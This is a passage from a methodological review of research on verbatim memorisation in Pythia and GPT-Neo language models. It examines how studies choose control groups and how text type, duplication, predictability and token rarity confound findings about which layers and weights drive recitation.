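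Each recollected passage has many unmemorised counterparts with similar values on every measured property, so close matches should be available as controls. But this similarity also means that the measured properties do not determine which of these passages the model memorises. An unmeasured covariate or chance makes the difference, and researchers cannot match controls on a covariate they have not measured.

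### Unpredictable prefixes

Sequences with predictable continuations were more likely to be memorised in all three categories. More surprisingly, so were sequences with high-perplexity prefixes, except in reconstruction. Prashanth and colleagues explain that an unusual prefix often occurs before only one continuation, so it identifies the text. In a template, a predictable prefix is more useful because it reveals the pattern.

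The explanation is reasonable, but the evidence is mixed. The paper's introduction seems to say the opposite, that low-perplexity prefixes enable recitation. The two statements may concern different comparisons. Memorised passages tend to be predictable throughout, so a direct comparison will show that their prefixes have low perplexity. A regression estimates the effect of a less predictable prefix when the continuation and all the other properties stay the same.

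There is also a technical difficulty. With 32 tokens in each half, the average loss over the full sequence is almost exactly the mean of the losses on the two halves:

$$L_{\text{full}} = \frac{L_{\text{prefix}} + L_{\text{cont}}}{2}$$

If the regression included all three perplexities, as the description implies, its weights are hard to interpret separately. In terms of loss, a weight of $a$ on the prefix and $c$ on the full sequence gives the prefix a total effect of $a + c/2$. With $a = 0.5$ and $c = -1.2$, the prefix's own weight is positive but its total effect is $-0.1$. It would be worth refitting the regression without the full-sequence measure before relying on the sign of the prefix's weight. Either way, a study should measure the prefix and the continuation separately, because two sequences with the same overall perplexity can differ in which half is harder to predict.

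### A study that splits the groups by score

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) examined many of the same properties in *Extending Memorization Dynamics in Pythia Models from Instance-Level Insights*. They took 1,000 of the 64-token sequences and scored each by the share of distinct n-grams (runs of *n* tokens) in its true continuation that appeared anywhere in the model's output. A sequence counted as memorised if its score was above 0.5, a much looser criterion than exact reproduction. They plotted Pythia 12B's scores against each property, separately for the two groups.

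Token frequency and repetition appeared to matter mainly for non-memorised text. As average token frequency rose, non-memorised sequences scored noticeably higher, while memorised sequences scored about the same. As repetitions rose from 1 to 60, memorised scores increased slightly. Non-memorised scores stayed near 0.15 up to about 20 repetitions, then fell abruptly to almost zero.

It would be a mistake to conclude that token frequency and copies need no matching in the memorised group. Zhang and colleagues formed the groups by splitting the sequences on the score itself, and this can hide a large effect. In an invented example, sequences above the threshold always average 0.8 and those below it always average 0.2:

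| | Share above 0.5 | Average above | Average below | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few copies | 10% | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.26 |
| Many copies | 50% | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.50 |

Copies nearly double the overall average but have no effect within either group, because they move sequences from one group to the other. There are signs of this in the study, where a larger proportion of sequences were memorised at higher repetition counts.

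The rise with token frequency could be partly an artefact of the score. Two unrelated passages made of common words will share some tokens and short phrases by chance, which raises the overlap even if the model has memorised nothing. The sudden fall after 20 repetitions is hard to reconcile with the nearly correct completions that Carlini and colleagues saw in heavily copied text. A sample of 1,000 probably contains few non-memorised sequences with that many copies, so a handful of unusual ones could produce the drop.

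### Do rare tokens help or hinder?

In the regressions of Prashanth and colleagues, a recollection candidate was more likely to be memorised if it had no rare tokens. They suggest that a model resists learning a rare token in a sequence because it starts out with a low probability. (Their discussion also says that they "confirm" a link that earlier research on machine translation had found between rare tokens and memorisation. In that research, however, rare tokens went with more memorisation, so the two studies agree only that rarity matters.)

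Zhang and Emami (2026), in *Memory Dial*, also found that rare text is harder to memorise in models other than Pythia. They sorted training sequences of equal length into three groups by token frequency and measured the total loss on the second part of each sequence. They did this for a model trained normally and for one whose training objective rewarded confident predictions more strongly, to increase memorisation.

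| Token frequency | Loss, ordinary training | Loss, stronger pressure | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 32.40 | 27.21 | 5.19 |
| Middle | 31.89 | 26.58 | 5.31 |
| Rare | 36.76 | 29.69 | 7.07 |

Rare text had the highest loss in both models, though it also improved the most. Loss did not fall steadily as frequency rose, since the middle group had slightly lower losses than the high-frequency group. More importantly, rare words are harder to predict even in text a model has never seen. Without a comparison with unseen text, we cannot tell from the first two columns whether rare text had higher loss because it was memorised less or because it is harder to predict.

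Other evidence suggests the opposite. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) measures "unintended memorisation", roughly the information a model holds about a particular text beyond what general patterns would supply. Among documents with some unintended memorisation, those with more rare words had much higher values. The most extreme document was a sequence of Japanese words in a mostly English training set of about 260,000 samples, and the model could reproduce all of it from a single token.

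Much of the conflict comes from the definition of memorisation. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) proposes comparing a model with one that did not train on the text, in order to ignore common knowledge and pick out rare, specific information. Exact extraction considers only the final predictions. In an invented example, two 32-token continuations have these total losses:

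| | Without training on the text | After training on it | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common words | 20 | 2 | 18 |
| Rare words | 80 | 30 | 50 |

The model learned far more about the rare text from training. But it now gives the correct tokens a geometric mean probability of 94% in the common text and only 39% in the rare one, so greedy decoding will probably reproduce the common text and fail on the rare one. A counterfactual measure would rank the rare text as more memorised, whereas the Pythia lists would include only the common one.

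The position of the rare tokens may matter too. According to their appendix, Prashanth and colleagues computed token frequencies on the continuation, where the model has to produce every token itself. The model only has to read the prefix, and a rare word there could help to identify the passage. This fits Stoehr and colleagues' suggestion that a model looks up paragraphs by their rare words. Both accounts can be true, and the easiest sequences to recite may be those with a distinctive prefix and an ordinary continuation.

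A control group for Pythia should therefore match token frequency in the prefix and the continuation separately. For the continuation, matching the frequency of the rarest token is as important as matching the average, because the model fails the extraction test if it gets a single token wrong.

### Why one pooled match is not enough

If predictors differ between the three categories, a comparison that pools them can give a misleading answer. Prashanth and colleagues justify their categories partly by reference to Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship within every subgroup reverses when the subgroups are combined. The same can happen when researchers compare an attention head's response to memorised text and controls. In this invented example, the memorised group consists mostly of much-copied text and the controls mostly of rare text:

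| | Memorised: number | Memorised: mean score | Controls: number | Controls: mean score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recitation candidates | 80 | 4 | 10 | 3 | +1 |
| Recollection candidates | 20 | 9 | 90 | 8 | +1 |
| All | 100 | 5 | 100 | 7.5 | −2.5 |

The head responds more strongly to memorised text in both categories, but appears to respond less strongly when the categories are pooled. Choosing 80 controls from the first category and 20 from the second would bring the control average down to 4 and recover the true difference of +1.

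Even when the proportions are right, a study that reports only a pooled figure can miss opposite effects in different categories. If the difference were +2 for recitation and −8 for recollection, the pooled difference across 80 recitation and 20 recollection sequences would be zero.

Covariate differences can cancel in the same way. If the controls average two more rare tokens per sequence than the memorised text among the 20 recollection candidates, and half a token fewer among the 80 recitation candidates, the overall averages are identical. A balance table for the full sample would then show no difference in rare tokens, although neither category is matched.

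The safest procedure is to sort the memorised sequences and the controls into the three categories, then match, check balance and report results within each category. Template controls will be the scarcest, since even the smallest model completes simple templates well. Sequences also need to be matched on text type within each category, because Prashanth and colleagues found that Pythia memorises a larger share of code than of prose in all three.

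## Code, licences and templates: how text type changed the layers found

Most of the Pile is prose, but much of the text that Pythia can reproduce is code, markup and boilerplate. Comparing memorised text with random controls therefore partly means comparing types of text, which models may process using different layers. In *Guess or Recall?*, Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025) argue that this affected the GPT-Neo study, whose dataset they found to be 54% code. They link different kinds of memorised text in Pythia to different layers, but their own controls have a similar problem.

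### What the memorised text consists of

The random samples that Prashanth and colleagues printed give a good idea of what Pythia recites. The prose is mostly web page boilerplate, religious text, and software licences or other legal text. It includes a Bible passage with 175 copies, a court's discussion of summary judgment with 86, and a food blog's description of itself with 52. The code is mostly HTML, CSS and JavaScript that defines common page elements or comes from popular page templates.

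To separate code from prose, the researchers fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, on books and GitHub code to score each sequence between 0 and 1. They labelled 500 sequences by hand, then counted scores up to 0.4 as code and scores from 0.525 as prose, leaving anything in between unlabelled. Code was memorised at a higher rate than prose at every model size.

In *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, researchers tested 300,000 sequences from each domain and sorted the domains into structural text (such as code and mathematical expressions), semi-structural text (such as legal documents) and free text.

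| Pythia model | Structural | Semi-structural | Free text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 75.1% | 19.4% | 5.5% |
| 2.8B | 76.3% | 17.2% | 6.5% |
| 12B | 74.3% | 17.1% | 8.6% |

The study sampled every domain equally, but the Pile's components differ greatly in size, so these figures are not shares of everything Pythia memorised. In Gao and colleagues' breakdown, GitHub makes up about 7.6% of one pass over the Pile, and computer-generated maths problems about 1.2%. If the study tested equal amounts of the three types, and the corpus were 10% structural, 10% semi-structural and 80% free text, the 12B model's memorised text would be about 46% structural, 11% semi-structural and 43% free. Structural text's share would still be more than four times its share of the corpus.

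The skew also depends on how a study defines memorisation. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* compared websites within C4, a web-crawl corpus. A site with a page for every US zip code scored very low, because a model can learn each page's template from the others, while a car dealer's listings scored high. An extraction test could well reverse this order, since template text is easy to complete. Both sites would count as "web crawl" in a corpus like the Pile, so matching on that label alone would not make them comparable.

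### Recovering the source of a sequence

The Pile's original files store the name of the component with each document. Pythia's tokenised training files contain only token numbers, and the public deduplicated Pile contains only text, so neither includes the component name. A researcher who wants to match on source therefore has to look it up in an index of the original Pile that includes the documents' metadata.

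Searching works best with a stretch of the training sequence that is longer than the 64-token window but stays within one document. A sign-up form may occur in thousands of documents from several components, but the few hundred tokens after it usually identify a single document.

A sequence's Pile component is only a rough guide to its type of text. GitHub contains licences and documentation in plain English, and the web crawl contains pages full of code. A study should therefore record both the component and the output of a classifier like that of Prashanth and colleagues. But their classifier was trained on books and code, so its scores for court citations or lists of addresses need checking by hand.

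### Sorting attention patterns with image networks

Dentan and colleagues asked whether the three categories of memorised text that Prashanth and colleagues proposed correspond to different processes inside the model. For a 64-token sequence, each attention head produces a 64 × 64 grid of weights showing how much each token attends to each earlier one. Viewed as an image, the grid has vertical bars at line breaks, because many later tokens attend to them, and diagonal lines where phrases repeat.

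Convolutional neural networks (CNNs), widely used to classify images, suit this task because they can detect a pattern wherever it occurs. Pythia 12B has 1,440 heads, so the researchers combined the 40 grids in each layer into one by taking either the maximum or the average at each position. The CNN then predicted the sequence's class from the resulting 36 images, one per layer.

The researchers trained the CNNs on 4,000 sequences per class and tested them on another 2,000. They kept the networks small and the training short so that the networks would detect only conspicuous differences. They repeated this with eight network configurations and three sizes of Pythia (2.8B, 6.9B and 12B), for 54 ways of dividing memorised text. They divided the text by number of copies, by whether it was code, by whether it followed a template, and by a new rule called Guess.

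A memorised sequence counts as guessed if it meets at least one of three conditions:

- It follows a repeating or incrementing template, as defined by Prashanth and colleagues.
- The prefix and continuation have a ROUGE-L score of at least 0.5.
- They have a ROUGE-3 score of at least 0.5.

ROUGE measures the overlap between two texts. ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If the series has $\ell$ words and the texts have $n_1$ and $n_2$, the score is

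$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2\ell}{n_1 + n_2}$$

In an invented example, the prefix is "light the lamp and close the door" and the continuation is "light the fire and close the gate". They share five of their seven words in order ("light the … and close the"), so the ROUGE-L score is 10/14, or 0.71. The ROUGE-3 score, which counts shared runs of three words, is 0.2 because only one run in five matches. The sequence still counts as guessed because of its ROUGE-L score.

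All other memorised sequences count as recalled. According to the abstract, they are recalled because they are heavily duplicated, but the rule does not depend on the number of copies.

### How well the categories fit

The researchers judged each division by its F1 score, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

They ranked the divisions by the F1 score of the worst class, so that one poorly defined class could not hide behind the others.

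| Classes | Lowest F1 | Mean F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-memorised, recited, reconstructed, recollected | 64.7% | 79.6% |
| Non-memorised, guessed, recalled | 89.0% | 89.9% |
| Non-memorised, template, other memorised | 87.7% | 90.7% |
| Non-memorised, more than 5 copies, other memorised | 80.8% | 85.1% |
| Non-memorised, code, other memorised | 75.6% | 81.3% |

Four classes are harder to tell apart than three, but this explains only part of the gap between the first two rows. On a scale where 0% is random guessing and 100% is perfect classification, the older categories reach about 53% and the new ones about 84%.

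Recollected text was the hardest class to identify. The CNNs labelled 18% of it as reconstructed and 9% as recited. One recollected example is a build file that lists software libraries, with only part of the name changing from one to the next. It fails the strict template test but clearly follows a pattern, and the Guess rule flags it.

The case for the ROUGE conditions is weaker, because using templates alone gives nearly the same lowest score and a slightly higher mean. Raising both ROUGE thresholds from 0.5 to 0.9 also makes little difference. The scores support separating text that largely repeats its prefix from other memorised text, but they don't show exactly where to draw the boundary.

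Dentan and colleagues also conclude that duplication makes no meaningful difference to how the model processes memorised text, since the best two divisions ignore the number of copies. But the CNNs separated text with more than five copies from rarer memorised text fairly well, with a lowest F1 of 80.8%. Although they may have done so partly by recognising templates, which are common in the rarer group, this result doesn't justify the paper's conclusion.

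### Which layers distinguished the classes

To find out which attention weights the CNNs relied on, the researchers traced their predictions back to the input:

1. For each sequence, they used a variant of the gradient to find positions in the grids that could raise the score of each class.
2. They subtracted the average for the wrong classes from the result for the correct one. This removes features that all classes share, such as each token's attention to itself.
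3. They set negative values to zero and multiplied the rest by the actual attention weights.
4. They averaged the results over all sequences in the class and over all the CNNs.

In Pythia 12B, guessed text scored highest in the lower layers, peaking at layer 6 of 36. The important positions formed diagonal lines where the attended tokens were in the prefix. The researchers interpret these lines as direct links between the prefix and the continuation, such as repetitions. Recalled text scored highest in the last layers, at positions just below the main diagonal, where each token attends to the few tokens before it. Non-memorised text scored highest in the middle layers.

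These scores show where the classes differ, not where the model produces the text. If layer 20 were essential for reciting a licence but behaved the same way on every kind of text, it would score close to zero because the CNN couldn't use it to tell the classes apart. A layer could also score highly because its attention pattern is distinctive, even if switching it off would leave the output unchanged. Dentan and colleagues acknowledge that the method is indirect and suggest follow-up ablations, which switch off parts of the model. They also left out the MLP blocks, which contain most of the model's parameters.

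### Could the CNNs be recognising text type?

Dentan and colleagues applied the Guess rule only to memorised text, so every guessed sequence repeats itself to some extent, whereas the non-memorised class was not selected for repetition. A repeated phrase could produce diagonal lines in the lower layers whether or not the model reproduces the continuation, in which case the layer 6 result would reflect repetition.

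Recalled text may have a similar problem, because the paper does not report matching the non-memorised class on domain or number of copies. About 84% of the 12B model's memorised sequences have at least six copies, while most text in the Pile has far fewer. The printed examples fit this pattern, since the recalled one is a news passage with 783 copies and the non-memorised one is academic prose with two.

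A difference in the amount of code alone could not explain the CNNs' accuracy. If, for example, 60% of recalled sequences and 10% of non-memorised ones were code, a classifier that labelled all code as recalled and everything else as non-memorised would be right only 75% of the time. The CNNs confused recalled and non-memorised text in only about 4% of cases. But they could have detected finer differences, such as the line breaks in a navigation menu or the numbering in a statute, as well as the effects of duplication.

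A rerun with matched controls would settle much of this. It would need four classes instead of three:

| Memorised class | Matched control |
|---|---|
| Guessed | Non-memorised text that also meets the Guess rule |
| Recalled | Non-memorised text that does not meet it |

Each control should come from the same Pile component as its memorised partner, with the same code or prose label and a similar number of copies. If the CNNs still separated recalled text from its controls, and still relied on the last layers, text type and duplication would be poor explanations for the result. If their accuracy at separating the two fell to near 50%, the original result would mostly reflect the choice of controls. If guessed text and its controls both showed the layer 6 pattern, that layer would be responding to repetition in general.

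A simpler check would be to train the same CNNs to distinguish non-memorised code from non-memorised prose. If they also relied on the first and last layers for this, the original layer profile would be weak evidence about memorisation.

### Does code explain the GPT-Neo result?

Dentan and colleagues suggest that code accounts for the lower-layer pattern that Stoehr and colleagues found. Code has strict syntax, so a model can predict much of it using simple connections in the early layers. Stoehr and colleagues left plenty of code in the dataset despite their keyword filter. They also found that splitting the paragraphs by loss instead of exact reproduction made the memorised group even more code-heavy.

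However, the 54% figure doesn't show that code caused the pattern. Code could only create a difference between the memorised paragraphs and the controls if the two groups contained different amounts of it, and Dentan and colleagues give a single figure for "the samples" without comparing the groups.

Suppose that lower layers account for a share $a$ of the gradient on code and $b$ on prose, whether or not the text is memorised. If 54% of the memorised group and a fraction $c$ of the controls are code, text type alone produces a difference of

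$$(0.54 - c)(a - b)$$

If $c$ is 0.08, close to GitHub's share of the Pile, a gap of 10 percentage points between the groups would require code and prose to differ by about 22 points. If $c$ is 0.40, the difference would have to be about 71 points. The second value is also plausible, because Stoehr and colleagues drew their controls from the same pool of paragraphs as the memorised text, not from the whole Pile. The remark about splitting by loss suggests that low-loss paragraphs contain more code, so $c$ is probably below 0.54, but nobody has reported its value. Measuring $a$ and $b$ on non-memorised text would be easy and show whether the explanation is possible.

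The explanation also fits the gradient results better than it fits the attention head. A head that completes code by linking repeated phrases should attend to the earlier copy of a phrase, but the head in GPT-Neo attends to rare tokens. Code could still affect how strongly that head responds, since variable names are often rare, but this is a different mechanism from the one the CNNs found in guessed text.

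### Skipping attention in the upper layers

Other evidence for the upper layers comes from Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal's *Analyzing Memorization in Large Language Models through the Lens of Model Attribution* (2025). They bypassed the attention in one layer at a time, so that each token kept its own information but received none from other tokens. They tested GPT-Neo models and four sizes of Pythia, from 1.4B to 12B.

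In GPT-Neo 1.3B, bypassing attention in any single layer in the last quarter of the model reduced memorisation considerably, with little loss on standard benchmarks. Pythia showed the same pattern, but the effect was smaller in larger models. Bypassing an early layer removed almost all memorisation but also left the model unable to write coherent text.

Dentan and colleagues think their results explain why removing attention near the top of the model should stop recitation without doing much other damage, since recalled text would rely on the last layers and ordinary text on the middle ones. They also consider the apparent conflict with Stoehr and colleagues resolved, because they attribute guessed text to the lower layers and recalled text to the upper ones.

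Menta and colleagues' experiment is more direct than the CNN analysis, but it can't rule out a role for the early layers. If damaging a layer leaves the model unable to write a sentence, the model will also fail to recite memorised text, whether or not that layer stored any of it. Their results are therefore compatible with memorised text depending on both early and late layers.

Benchmarks are also a poor control for exact recitation, which is much easier to disrupt. If bypassing a layer lowered the model's per-token accuracy on all text from 99.5% to 96%, the chance of reproducing 32 tokens in a row would fall from 85% to 27%, assuming the tokens are independent. Accuracy on a test of one-word answers would fall by only 3.5 points. General damage could therefore look like a selective loss of memory. There is a hint of this in the benchmark results, where scores fell more on tests of predicting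 how a text continues (LAMBADA and HellaSwag) than on reasoning questions (PIQA and ARC-Easy).

A fairer control would be non-memorised text from the same domain. The researcher would record the model's own 32-token continuations before the change and count how many it still produces afterwards. If these continuations stayed the same far more often than equally predictable memorised ones, the upper layers would have a special role in recitation. Running the test separately on guessed and recalled text would also check Dentan and colleagues' account, which predicts a larger effect on recalled text.

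### Working within one domain

In *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025) avoided mixing domains by using only the Pile's Wikipedia text. They searched GPT-Neo 125M for circuits, which are small sets of connections between components that are enough to produce a behaviour.

The first comparison paired a memorised prefix, shortened until the model was one token away from reciting the text, with a similar non-memorised sentence. One pair, for example, had a sentence about a South Korean fencer and one about a South Korean sprinter. The second comparison used a shortened prefix followed by either the true next token or the token the model preferred. The smallest circuits had 141 connections (0.43% of the total) for the first comparison and 14 (0.04%) for the second.

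The researchers then tested the circuits on other parts of the Pile. To block recitation, they replaced the activity in the 14-connection circuit with activity from text that had diverged from the memorised sequence. The table shows how often the model still predicted the memorised token.

| Domain | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 77.6% | 10.2% |
| Enron emails | 86.4% | 20.5% |
| Common Crawl | 90.5% | 4.5% |

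Starting recitation was harder than blocking it. On Common Crawl, the same circuit raised the share of memorised tokens from 5.2% to only 23.8%. Lasy and colleagues suggest that different domains may trigger recitation in different ways, while blocking may work simply by promoting other tokens. They did not test whether the circuit disrupts predictable non-memorised text just as much, so the successful transfer does not show that the circuit is specific to memorisation.

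Their study also shows the drawbacks of using a single domain. The model reproduced only 4,047 of about 16 million Wikipedia examples (0.025%), and the examples in the paper are mostly short biographies of athletes with nearly identical wording. Although the domain is constant, much of this text is closer to a template than to a remembered passage.

### Filter, match or report separately

A researcher can deal with text type by removing code, by matching controls on domain, or by reporting each domain separately. These methods can give different results. In an invented example, an attention head scores 6 on all code, memorised or not. On prose, it scores 3 if the text is memorised and 2 if not. Code makes up 75% of the memorised group and 10% of the random controls.

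| Method | Memorised | Controls | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random controls | 5.25 | 2.40 | +2.85 |
| Code removed | 3.00 | 2.00 | +1.00 |
| Controls matched on domain | 5.25 | 5.00 | +0.25 |
| Reported separately: code | 6.00 | 6.00 | 0 |
| Reported separately: prose | 3.00 | 2.00 | +1.00 |

Removing code is the simplest option, but it discards much of what the model has memorised and prevents the study from examining how the model recites code. If 54% of the 442 memorised paragraphs in the GPT-Neo study are code, only about 200 would remain. The remaining prose would also still vary in type, so a study could still compare licences with novels. Keyword filters are especially unreliable, and the one used in the GPT-Neo study missed some code.

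Exact matching on domain keeps all the memorised text. With over 140 million sequences to choose from, non-memorised code is easy to find, although it gets harder when the controls must also match on number of copies and predictability. The main drawback is that the result is an average dominated by the most common domain. In the example, most of the pairs are code, so the average effect is only a quarter of the real effect in prose.

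Some evidence suggests that results need to be reported separately for each type of text. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* replaced each attention head's output with the average of the other heads in its layer and measured how much the recited text changed. Within a domain, largely the same heads mattered from one sequence to the next, but only a small subset mattered across most domains. An average over all domains could miss the heads that matter in fewer of them.

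The drawback is that splitting 1,000 matched pairs evenly among the Pile's 22 components leaves about 45 in each, which makes the standard error nearly five times as large. Testing 144 heads in each component also means 3,168 tests, of which about 158 would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. Four broad groups (code and markup, legal and religious text, web boilerplate, and other prose) would leave 250 pairs in each and only double the standard error.

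Matching and separate reporting also work well together. A researcher can match each memorised sequence with a control of the same text type from the same Pile component, then report results for each of the four groups alongside the overall result. Removing code makes sense only if the research question is about prose alone.

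## Controls split by duplication count: the 2026 study of Pythia's training

Eichin and colleagues studied how memorisation develops during training and which of Pythia's weights are involved. They used one control group with few copies and another with many, to separate the effect of memorisation from that of duplication. The second group makes their results much easier to interpret. But the memorised text was also easier to predict than the controls, which probably explains part of what they found.

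### Four groups of 32 sequences

For each deduplicated model from 160M to 6.9B parameters, the researchers sampled 32 sequences from each of four groups. The recited and recollected groups come from the public list of memorised sequences, and the "control-duplicated" and "control" groups come from sequences not on that list. Both pairs are split at the usual cut-off of five copies, using the public counts for the 32-token continuation.

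All 128 sequences passed a filter that rejects code characters, heavy capitalisation, more than five digits and repeated substrings. They are mostly ordinary English, so code cannot explain a difference between the groups. The results therefore don't cover code, which makes up a large share of what Pythia memorises. The filter also does not balance types of prose, such as Bible verses and news reports.

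The controls come from the end of the training data, which Eichin and colleagues describe as unseen by every checkpoint but the last. This may be wrong, because the deduplicated models should have started their second pass through the corpus around step 99,000 of 143,000, so text at the end of training would repeat text from the first pass. Either way, the controls come only from the end of training, while the memorised sequences come from all of it. This difference may not matter in Pythia, because Biderman and colleagues found that a sequence's position in training did not affect whether the model memorised it. But *Studying Memorization Dynamics in Large Language Models Across Pre-Training* reports a strong recency bias in another model, OLMo-2 13B.

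In the paper's main text, the control-duplicated sequences occur more than five times, but in the appendix the range for both control groups is "five or fewer". The appendix probably contains a typing error, given the group's name. But if the code used that range, the study had no heavily duplicated controls, and the agreement between its two control groups would be uninformative.

### Splitting a change in loss into three factors

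Every training step changes the weights, which raises or lowers the loss on any given sequence. The method divides this change among its sources, such as one training sequence, the rest of the batch, or weight decay (a rule that shrinks all the weights slightly at each step). The contribution of a source $\rho$ to the change in loss on sequence $x$ is

$$I^{\rho}(x) = -\,\|\Phi(x)\| \;\, \|u^{\rho}\| \;\, \cos\big(\Phi(x), u^{\rho}\big)$$

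Here $\Phi(x)$ is the gradient of the loss on $x$, averaged along the path from the old weights to the new ones, and $u^{\rho}$ is the part of the weight update that comes from the source. The three factors are:

- sensitivity, or how strongly the loss on $x$ reacts to changes in the weights
- update size, or how far the source moves the weights
- alignment, which is 1 if the update points in the best direction for lowering the loss on $x$, 0 if it makes no difference, and negative if it raises the loss

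For example, with a sensitivity of 2 and an update size of 0.01, an alignment of 0.35 lowers the loss by 0.007, and an alignment of 0.18 lowers it by 0.0036.

Eichin, Du and colleagues (2025) introduced the decomposition in *ExPLAIND*. They recorded the training of three small networks and reproduced all the networks' classification decisions by adding up the contributions. Pythia's released checkpoints are too far apart for this and lack the optimiser's internal state. In the 2026 study, Eichin and colleagues therefore simulated a single update at each of 33 checkpoints, using a batch of 1,024 training sequences plus the sampled sequences. The results describe what one more exposure would do at that point in training, not what the real exposures did. One advantage is that every sequence gets the same simulated exposure, however many copies it has.

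### What the duplicated controls add

The main measurement is self-alignment, the alignment between a sequence's gradient and the update that the same sequence produces. These are the approximate averages for Pythia 1B through most of training:

| | Five copies or fewer | More than five copies |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised | 0.25 | 0.3 to 0.4 |
| Not memorised | 0.18 | 0.18 |

Comparing the recited group only with ordinary rare controls would have shown a gap of about 0.17, but not whether it came from memorisation or duplication. If duplication alone raised self-alignment, the control-duplicated group would score higher than the rare controls, but it does not. Memorised text scores higher than controls in both columns, so the gap is not simply due to a difference in the number of copies.

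From about step 256 onwards, updates from the rest of the training data tended to raise the loss on recited sequences, and this effect grew until the end of training. Weight decay also worked against these sequences. For the other three groups, alignment with the other training data stayed near zero. Eichin and colleagues conclude that training keeps partly overwriting recited text, which therefore needs many copies to restore it, but leaves recollected text largely unaffected. The control-duplicated group shows that having more than five copies is not enough to make a sequence conflict with other training data. But the study has no group of equally predictable text that the model has not memorised, and any sequence with an unusually low loss may be easier to make worse than to improve, whether or not it is memorised.

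One weakness of the argument from equal control groups is that a small effect of copying would be easy to miss with 32 sequences per group. If self-alignment had a standard deviation of 0.1 within each group, the difference between two groups would have a standard error of 0.025. A true difference of 0.05 could then go undetected, although it would be most of the 0.07 by which recollected text exceeds its controls.

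The range "more than five" is also wide. Recited examples can have thousands of copies, whereas most controls in this range probably have far fewer, because few sequences are copied that often and those that are tend to be memorised. Copying could have no effect at 10 copies and a large one at 2,000. Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, found a similar pattern when testing whether low loss can be used to identify sentences from the training data. The study looked up exact copy counts for sentences from six novels and scored how well the loss of OLMo-2 1B separated them from similar sentences outside the corpus (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect).

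| Copies in the training data | Score |
|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | 0.66 |
| 10 to 99 | 0.59 |
| 100 to 999 | 0.57 |
| Famous lines, median about 1,200 | 0.83 |

The score did not rise until about a thousand copies. Even then, duplication may not be the cause, since these lines are also famous. A control-duplicated group made up mostly of sequences with 10 or 20 copies would therefore be weak evidence about text with thousands of copies. Reporting the median number of copies in each group would show how serious this problem is.

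### Differences that appear before the model has seen the text

The loss on recited sequences fell below that of the controls by step 256, and the loss on recollected sequences did so by step 1,000. Eichin and colleagues take this as a sign that memorised and non-memorised text separate very early in training. But the model had seen hardly any of these sequences by then. At step 1,000 it had processed 0.7% of its training data, so a sequence with five copies, some of them read twice, would have had about a 5% chance of appearing. At step 256, even a sequence with 100 copies would have had only about a 23% chance.

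Most of the early gap must therefore have another cause. Some recollected text may have near-copies that the exact count misses, but the simpler explanation is that the memorised sequences were easier to predict from the start. Self-alignment was also higher for memorised text from the beginning of training. Because this difference existed before learning, it cannot be a trace of memorisation, but it could still make memorisation more likely, which is roughly what the researchers argue when they say that self-alignment enables it.

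Token rarity is one property that could affect self-alignment directly. If the weights moved exactly along a sequence's own gradient, its self-alignment would be close to 1. It is lower because AdamW, the optimiser used for Pythia, divides the gradient on each weight by a typical recent value. With $g_i$ for the gradient on weight $i$ and $d_i$ for that typical value, self-alignment is approximately

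$$\frac{\sum_i g_i^2 / d_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i g_i^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_i g_i^2 / d_i^2}}$$

This equals 1 if every $d_i$ is the same. For two weights with equal gradients but typical values of 1 and 0.01, it is 0.71. Rare tokens create such differences because a token's input embedding weights receive a gradient only when that token occurs. Eichin and colleagues estimated the typical values from 256 sequences, or about 524,000 tokens. For a token absent from all of them, their formula gives a typical value of zero, and only a tiny constant prevents division by zero. A sequence containing such a token would produce an enormous embedding update.

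Embeddings were the largest source of self-alignment in both control groups. If the controls contain more rare tokens than the memorised text, as earlier studies of Pythia suggest, the difference in rarity could account for part of the gap. Repeating the measurement without embeddings, or with controls matched on their rarest token, would show how much.

The prediction experiment points to the same imbalance. The researchers trained a linear classifier to tell the 64 memorised sequences from the 64 controls, using measurements from one checkpoint at a time. At step 256 it was right 67% to 69% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, even though the model had seen less than 0.2% of its training data. At step 10,000 the results for the 1B model were:

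| Information used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Loss (cross-entropy) alone | 84.4% |
| Sensitivity, update size and three alignments | 75.0% |
| Both | 90.6% |

Loss alone distinguished the groups with 84.4% accuracy, so their loss distributions differed considerably. If the distributions had been the same, loss would have done little better than guessing.

The improvement from 84.4% to 90.6% is 8 more correct answers out of 128 (116 instead of 108). Chance would be an unlikely explanation if the added features corrected eight errors and introduced none ($p \approx 0.008$), but a reasonable one if they corrected 14 and introduced six ($p \approx 0.12$). The 6.9B model's improvement, from 77.3% to 88.3%, is more convincing. However, self-alignment added almost nothing when the classifier already used the loss. Most of the improvement came from sensitivity and from alignment with other training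 data and weight decay. This is further reason to suspect that the self-alignment gap largely reflects predictability.

### Lower layers and MLP blocks

Eichin and colleagues also broke down their measurements by part of the model. Memorised sequences were most sensitive to weight changes in the lower layers, where their self-alignment was also highest. Interference from other training data was concentrated in layers 0 to 3. These findings broadly agree with the gradient results for GPT-Neo, but not with the studies that associated recalled text with upper layers.

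Among component types, MLP blocks contributed the most to self-alignment in memorised text, and about half as much in the controls. The controls' total self-alignment is also about half that of the recited group, so MLP blocks account for a similar share of the total in both. The recollected group's total is only about 40% above that of the controls, so MLP blocks account for a larger share in recollected text than in the controls.

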